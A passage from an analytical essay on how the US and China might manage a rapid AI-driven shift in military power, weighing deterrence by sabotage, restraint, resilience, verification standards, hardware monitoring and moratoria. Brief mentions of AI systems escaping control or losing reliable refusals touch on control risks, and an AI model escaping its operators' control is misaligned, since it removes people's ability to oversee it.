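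Fearon rejects the first assumption, that AGI could disarm a nuclear power. If leaders agreed with him, they would have much less reason to attack. But if he is right and leaders do not believe him, they might start a war to prevent an advantage that AGI could not have provided.

### Would a faster run-up be safer?

Political scientist Sarah Kreps and former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage disagree about the speed of AI progress in their essays for Kreps and colleagues. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives. Rivals cannot count each other's software as they count missiles, so they assume the worst, and a longer period gives them more chances to miscalculate. She argues quicker progress could be safer if governments could see it happening.

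She also expects AGI to help once it exists. A government could use it to simulate how sanctions or a blockade would affect a rival and how the rival would interpret them. If both sides' systems produced similar forecasts, each would be less likely to misread the other. This may be optimistic. Governments would still have reasons to bluff about their strength and resolve, and a simulation based on false information could make a government wrongly confident.

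Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous because competition leads companies and governments to cut corners. He notes that AI companies sometimes used to hold back finished models for many months, whereas outside testers now often get only days or weeks. During the Cold War, governments had years to develop ideas such as mutually assured destruction and to make a habit of talking to each other's armed forces. He fears AI could transform the military situation within weeks.

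Brundage describes two ways AI could lead to war. In a "flash war", automated systems on both sides would respond to each other so quickly that the fighting would escalate before people understood it. In the second, a state would attack because it believed a rival would soon be able to neutralise its nuclear weapons. He calls such an attack pre-emptive, but it would be preventive.

The two also expect different timelines. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which looks slow after the progress of 2026. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. His prediction that AI would surpass people at nearly all coding and mathematics by the end of 2025 was too early, and in October 2026 OpenAI's agents still could not finish most two- to four-hour research tasks without help.

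Much of the disagreement arises because Kreps combines speed with visibility. In a slow run-up that everyone could observe, rivals would know roughly where they stood, and most of her reason for fearing delay would disappear. Her argument gives no reason to expect a fast, secret race to be safe. Her case therefore supports openness more strongly than speed. The collection's editors suggest that the dispute may depend on whether competition makes openness less likely.

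Kreps cites the crises between 1945 and 1962 as examples of the effects uncertainty can have. The Cuban crisis is an awkward example, because American satellites had shown a year earlier which side had more missiles.

A shorter run-up leaves less time for something to go wrong, but it lowers the total risk only if the yearly risk rises by a smaller proportion than the pace does. Kreps gives no reason to expect that, and Brundage gives no estimate showing the opposite.

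Researchers could gather evidence on this without waiting for a crisis. They could check whether companies disclose less about their models when competition is fiercest, as Brundage's argument implies. The recent record is mixed. OpenAI published its pretraining results in November 2026, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind METR's study of its progress. Researchers could also ask American and Chinese analysts to estimate the other country's capabilities before new models come out. Errors that grew when progress was fastest, even with regular disclosure, would undermine Kreps's case for speed. Errors that built up mostly during long periods with little disclosure would support her concern about ambiguity.

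Neither Tingley nor Abbink and colleagues ran a laboratory test of compression. Such a test would be more direct if it also varied how much of the power shift the players could see. Brundage's view predicts more attacks when the shift is fast, even if players can see it clearly, while Kreps's predicts the most attacks when it is slow and hidden.

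## Proposals for managing a rapid AI-driven change in military power

Kreps and Brundage disagree about which pace of AI progress would be safest, but neither the United States nor China can set that pace alone. A government can influence who leads, how much rivals can see, how well each side could withstand an attack and, if others agree, how fast the technology advances. Writers on AI have proposed six main strategies for doing this, some of which would undermine others.

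### Keeping a lead and offering a deal

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner wants the United States and its allies to reach superintelligence about two years before China and to spend part of that lead on safety. They might, for example, delay six months at a critical moment to gain more assurance that people can control the new systems. A country two years ahead would still lead by eighteen months after such a delay, but a country only two months ahead would fall four months behind, so he expects it to keep racing.

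Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States offer its adversaries a deal once it is clearly going to win. They would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence in return for a share of its peaceful benefits and a guarantee that the United States would not interfere in their affairs. He models this on nuclear policy, in which the United States offered help with civilian nuclear technology as part of a system to stop the bomb from spreading.

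The plan works only if American laboratories can keep their secrets and China waits for the offer. Aschenbrenner himself expects countries to have a strong incentive to disable an enemy's computers before the enemy has turned superintelligence into weapons. He hopes the deal would prevent such an attack, but the United States would make the offer only after its victory was clear, and China's reason to attack would be strongest before then. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a similar objection to a government-led American project. Satellites could easily find its computing centre, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not believe China would sit idle while the project ran. A stronger United States could also later break its guarantee of non-interference.

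Nuclear history is less encouraging than Aschenbrenner suggests. The closest precedent for a deal between a clear leader and its main rival is the Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed in 1946, when it alone had the bomb. Under the plan, an international authority would control atomic energy and the United States would eventually give up its weapons. The Soviet Union refused and built its own bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed in 1968, when both superpowers had large arsenals and a shared interest in keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

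Aschenbrenner could reply that the Soviet Union refused because it expected to catch up, whereas a state two years behind in superintelligence would not expect to. This is reasonable if the lead is as decisive as he thinks, but the prospect of being unable to catch up would also give China more reason to act early. An offer would be easier to believe if the United States made it before anyone had won and was bound by its terms too, although the United States would have to give up some of its lead.

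### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes deterrence by sabotage. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They call this plan mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, and believe it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

The threatened response could become more severe in stages:

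- spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings
- covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or bribing an insider to damage a model
- open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply
- missile strikes on data centres or power stations
- threats against targets unrelated to AI

Hendrycks and colleagues think that missile strikes would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that a state could protect its AI project. An underground data centre might take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and push the project's cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and hackers and insiders could still reach it. To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to tell each other in advance how they would respond to particular actions, put large data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them, a step they compare to the ABM Treaty. Inspections,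 perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a site was complying, could help a government tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service.

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, criticizes this plan in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, unevenly across different fields, so there would be no obvious moment to strike. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. A state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked might also be able to block the attack, which would encourage both sides to hurry. Nuclear deterrence rested on neither side being able to gain by striking first, and Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses this logic by making first strikes the normal way to keep order.

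Even a small error rate could matter a great deal under such a system. Suppose that two governments each review the other's AI projects every month, and that each review has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly finding a bid for dominance. Over three years they would carry out 72 reviews, and the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 52 per cent (1 − 0.99⁷²).

*Superintelligence Strategy* contains a partial answer. A false alarm that led to a spoiled training run would be much less serious than one that led to a missile strike, and hackers don't need to hit hundreds of sites at once. Hendrycks and colleagues also single out AI research that runs entirely without people as especially dangerous. But progress towards this looks gradual so far. Between March and October 2026, OpenAI's agents doubled the share of medium-length research tasks they could finish alone, and nobody could have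 said on which day this became a threat.

Covert sabotage is also hard to recognize, which weakens it as a deterrent. Training runs often go wrong by themselves, and Hendrycks and colleagues count this as an advantage because it hides the saboteur. But a government that cannot tell sabotage from a software fault may not notice that its rival has carried out the threat, or may blame its rival for an accident. Threats higher on the escalation ladder would do more damage but are less credible.

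### Promising restraint

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They call such a threat "trampling". They argue that reassuring rivals is in America's own interest, because a preventive war with a near-equal would be extremely damaging to the United States even if it won.

A state can make a promise more believable by accepting a cost. Such costs can be divided into four kinds by when the state incurs them and whether its later behaviour affects them.

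| Type of signal | When the state pays | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public promise that puts its reputation at risk | A dominant state may no longer need a good reputation |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money it cannot recover | An aggressive state would pay too |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Upkeep of a foreign base | An aggressive state would pay too |
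| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if it keeps its word | Assets placed in escrow | The deposit might have to be enormous |

An invented example shows why most of these fail. Suppose that dominating its rivals would be worth 100 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one. If a government spends 20 to show good intentions, its rivals learn very little, because an aggressive government would also spend 20 to avoid a war and gain the 100. It might even be more willing to spend the money than a restrained one. A refundable deposit of 20 also fails, because an aggressive government would forfeit it to gain 100. The deposit would have to be more than 100 to change that government's choice.

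A rapid change in power makes the problem worse. If AI made the country ten times richer, a deposit of 120 might matter to it about as much as 12 does today. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, in which a state's intentions change after it has made a promise. A new president may want different things from the last one, and leaders who are sincere today may be tempted to break their promises once they have overwhelming power. The models in which costly signals work best assume that intentions stay fixed. Very fast change would help slightly, because the leaders who made the promise would probably still be in office when it was tested, but it would not reduce that temptation.

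The other approach is to make domination impossible. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. The United States might build only AI systems that could not design decisive weapons, or that refused to do so even when their operators asked. If rivals were certain of this, they would have nothing to fear from American intentions. The obstacles are formidable:

- Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse requests reliably.
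- Rivals would have to check every system they knew about and also satisfy themselves that no secret ones existed.
- A system that never worked on weapons might still make scientific discoveries that others could turn into weapons.
- Each system would have to refuse to help build a successor that lacked the same guarantee.

Patell and Guest warn that the last of these could itself be dangerous, because a system whose principles survived every later generation would be hard to correct if its developers had chosen those principles badly. As a more modest step, they suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how a system should behave. This would be a signal rather than a guarantee, since someone could rewrite the document later.

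Their best reply to these difficulties is that a promise need not be perfect. Suppose China thought there was a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage was possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then get it, and a 50 per cent chance that it would use it to trample China. The combined risk would be 12.5 per cent. If a preventive war would be a tenth as bad for China as being trampled, and would be sure to remove the danger, China would have reason to attack. But if American promises lowered the last figure from 50 to 20 per cent, the combined risk would fall to 5 per cent and China would no longer have reason to attack. China might also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the promise would need to hold only until then.

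Restraint might not be enough if China became certain that the advantage was real and that the United States was about to get it. By the same arithmetic, American promises alone would then have to bring the chance of trampling below 10 per cent. Patell and Guest think that combining many measures with technical breakthroughs might achieve this, but they don't claim that any measure available now would.

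### Building resilience

A state can also try to ensure that no sudden advance leaves it helpless. In April 2026, Frelinger and Mueller, at RAND, proposed one version of this, called "AGI Rideout" and modelled on second-strike nuclear forces. Mueller divides the ways to discourage an attack into denial (making the attack likely to fail), punishment (making the attacker suffer for it) and reassurance (convincing the other side that it will be safe if it does not attack).

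Mazarr's alternative to MAIM uses all three. Under what he calls Resilient Equilibrium, the United States would disperse, conceal and harden its AI facilities, and protect power grids and other essential services. It would keep enough means of retaliation that no attacker could expect to avoid it. It would try to stay roughly level with its rivals in AI and invest heavily in intelligence on their progress. The United States and China would also formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes.

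Mazarr wrote early in 2026 that misuse of AI could start to pose serious dangers within months. Agents broke into 395 organisations that August, which suggests he was right. Resilience would help against such attacks whether or not a great power was behind them. It also depends less on trust than the other strategies, because a government can protect its own networks without anyone else's agreement.

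Mazarr wants data centres protected so that nobody is tempted to strike first, while Hendrycks and colleagues want them exposed so that nobody dares to seek dominance. Both appeal to the Cold War, when the superpowers protected their missiles but, under the ABM Treaty, mostly left their cities undefended. The analogy doesn't settle the disagreement, because a data centre is neither a retaliatory weapon nor a city. The security dilemma also arises here, since a rival might see a hardened data centre either as protection against attack or as preparation for a bid for dominance.

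Countries could reduce this problem by concentrating on measures that are useful only for survival. Decoys for missile launchers, backup command links and spare transformers do little to help a country conquer anyone. If China were confident that its nuclear forces would survive whatever American AI produced, it would have much less reason to attack an American data centre, so the United States might benefit from Chinese resilience. American officials would find that hard to accept because they have long preferred forces that could limit the damage from a nuclear war.

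Mazarr's strategy also depends on his forecast that superintelligence will arrive gradually. He argues that even in a sudden advance, the promises, intelligence and protected systems already in place would act as "shock absorbers". That seems right for threats that a government has prepared for, but it is less convincing for a discovery that defeats the preparations themselves, such as a new way to find submarines.

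### Making military AI recognisable

In *Dual Use Deception*, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that two features of a technology affect whether states can agree to limit it: how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply it is embedded in the armed forces and the economy. If outsiders can't tell the uses apart, inspectors need intrusive access to detect cheating. If the technology is also widely embedded, that access exposes many unrelated secrets. AI presents both problems, because its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and it is widely embedded.

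How easy military AI is to recognise depends partly on its design, so leading states and firms could set standards that make it easier. For example, they might run military models only in declared facilities, on separate chips, or with digital signatures that an inspector could check without seeing what the model does. If a few companies supplied most of the world's advanced chips and models, their standards could spread without every country having to negotiate a treaty.

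The SALT II agreement of 1979 provides a precedent. It counted bombers that carried long-range cruise missiles differently from those that did not, so the negotiators required differences between the two that related to what the aircraft could do and were visible in satellite images. Engineers had to add or preserve these differences deliberately.

But anyone with a copy of a civilian model can give it a military task in seconds, whereas removing a bomber's bomb bay takes much longer. The standards would identify only the military systems that a state was willing to mark, and the dangerous ones might be those it left unmarked. This is a serious objection to using the standards to limit total military capability, but they would work better for narrower purposes. For instance, if both sides kept AI that advises on nuclear launches on separate, declared equipment, each might worry less that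 an ordinary data centre was part of the other's nuclear command system. Disabling an ordinary data centre would also be safer if nobody could mistake that for an attack on nuclear forces.

Vaynman and Volpe's approach needs cooperation from companies as well as governments. Companies have little reason to accept restrictions that their competitors ignore, though export rules or large government contracts could give them one. Standards also take time to negotiate, and a standard based on how military models look today might not cover the ones that matter in two years.

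### Slowing down by agreement

A moratorium would stop or slow the shift directly. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Katzke and Futerman argue that self-interest alone should lead the United States and China to prefer cooperation, because a race risks both war and the loss of control over AI.

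Aschenbrenner calls the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful". He reasons that a government that takes superintelligence seriously enough to fear it will also see that falling a few months behind could put it at a permanent disadvantage. Hendrycks and colleagues add that armed forces want many of the capabilities that a moratorium would ban, such as hacking, and that each side would continue in secret if it could not check on the other.

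Whether self-interest favours a pause depends mainly on how dangerous each government thinks the race is. In an invented example, a lasting pause is worth 60 to each of two states, winning a race is worth 100, losing it is worth 10, and a disaster that ruins both is worth 0. If there is no disaster, each state has an even chance of winning when both race, and a state that races alone always wins. The table shows how confident a state must be that its rival is complying with the pause before it prefers to comply too.

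| Chance that a race ends in disaster | Value of cheating on a rival that complies | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 90 | No level is enough |
| 50 per cent | 50 | 69 per cent |
| 70 per cent | 30 | 31 per cent |

At 10 per cent, each state would cheat even if it knew that the other was complying. At 50 per cent, both prefer a pause that holds, but each would still race if it expected the other to, so better monitoring could be enough to make the pause work. Much of the disagreement between supporters and opponents of a moratorium is therefore about which figure in the left-hand column is right. Governments may disagree about this too, and a pause requires both to consider the risk high.

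AI chips might eventually be able to monitor their own use. In 2025 Petrie, Aarne and colleagues proposed "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", in which each chip would sit in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a secure processor. The processor would check that the chip's work followed agreed rules and could block work that did not. Traditional inspections can expose a government's secrets, but this system would let a government show that it was complying with a limit on large training runs without revealing what it was training.

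According to Patell and Guest, the technology might take several years to develop. Replacing old chips would take longer. If every new chip carried the guarantee from a certain day, and the world's computing power kept growing at the 2.5-fold a year that MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in early 2025, chips without the guarantee would supply only about 6 per cent of the total after three years. But they would still provide as much computing power as the whole world had when the rule began. If the AI work that each unit of computing power can do also kept growing tenfold a year, the old chips would become far more useful to a cheat while the guarantee was spreading. A pause would have to include those chips, or slow the research that makes them more useful.

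### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China moved slightly closer to some of these ideas in 2026. At a summit in Washington in September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that they also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The two governments scheduled the next round of talks for November.

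Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described the agenda on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump said in September he was reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

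Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This is broader than the November 2024 statement by President Biden and Xi, which affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent's account, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), comes from the American side. China's report of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), describes a plan to develop steps towards a relationship of "strategic stability".

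Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the pledge would work. The word "involved" covers both an officer who has an hour to question an AI's advice and one who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets, and a rival could not tell the difference from outside. The word "major" is just as vague. The pledge might reduce the risk of the "flash war" that Brundage fears, but it does not limit how powerful military AI can become.

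The incident channel looks more useful, at least for accidents. It would let each government report that its own system had escaped control, which could have helped the participants in RAND's cyberattack exercise. The other government would still have to believe the message, and a state planning a deliberate attack could use the channel to lie.

The summits did not slow the competition. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, and Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global regulation of AI while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. American policy is therefore closest to Aschenbrenner's first step, keeping ahead, but it includes some of the communication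 his critics want. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Comparing the strategies

The table compares how each strategy would affect a shift in power and how well it would work if the shift took months instead of years.

| Strategy | Slows the shift? | Makes it visible? | Makes it survivable? | If change takes months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead, then a deal | No, though the leader may pause briefly | No, since it relies on secrecy | Only if rivals can trust the deal | Works only if the lead already exists, and tempts rivals to attack early |
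| Threat of sabotage | Yes, if sabotage succeeds | Yes, through spying and perhaps inspection | No | Leaves little time to tell a real threat from a false one |
| Restraint | No | Partly, by revealing intentions | Yes, if the promise holds | Promises are quick to make, but guarantees are not ready |
| Resilience | No | No, and hiding facilities makes it harder to see | Yes | Only existing protections and quick measures help |
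| Recognisable military AI | No | Yes, for the systems that states mark | Partly, by preventing mistaken attacks | Helps only if the standards are already in use |
| Moratorium | Yes | Yes, if it includes monitoring | It buys time to adapt | Hard to negotiate in time, and cheats could gain a lot quickly |

None of the six proposals does all three, and combining them is hard. A country that hides its data centres makes inspections less reliable, while one that hardens them weakens its rival's threat to sabotage them. A country that keeps a two-year lead has to ask its rival to trust a promise when the lead is largest. Restraint and resilience fit together best, because a state with secure retaliatory forces depends less on its rival's promises, and fewer of its leaders will see a preventive war as their last chance.

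If the change took place over months, it would most weaken the proposals for a moratorium and for recognisable military AI, because both need negotiations. The talks that produced the ABM Treaty and SALT I took two and a half years, even though satellites were available to check compliance. Sabotage could be faster if hackers already had access to a rival's systems, but leaders would have to act on poorer evidence. Resilience would depend on what a government had built before the change began and on measures it could take in weeks, such as moving launchers or disconnecting networks.

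The preparations that take longest have to start before it is clear whether they will be needed. If guarantees built into chips take several years to develop and several more to spread, a government that waits for proof of a fast transition will go through the transition without them.
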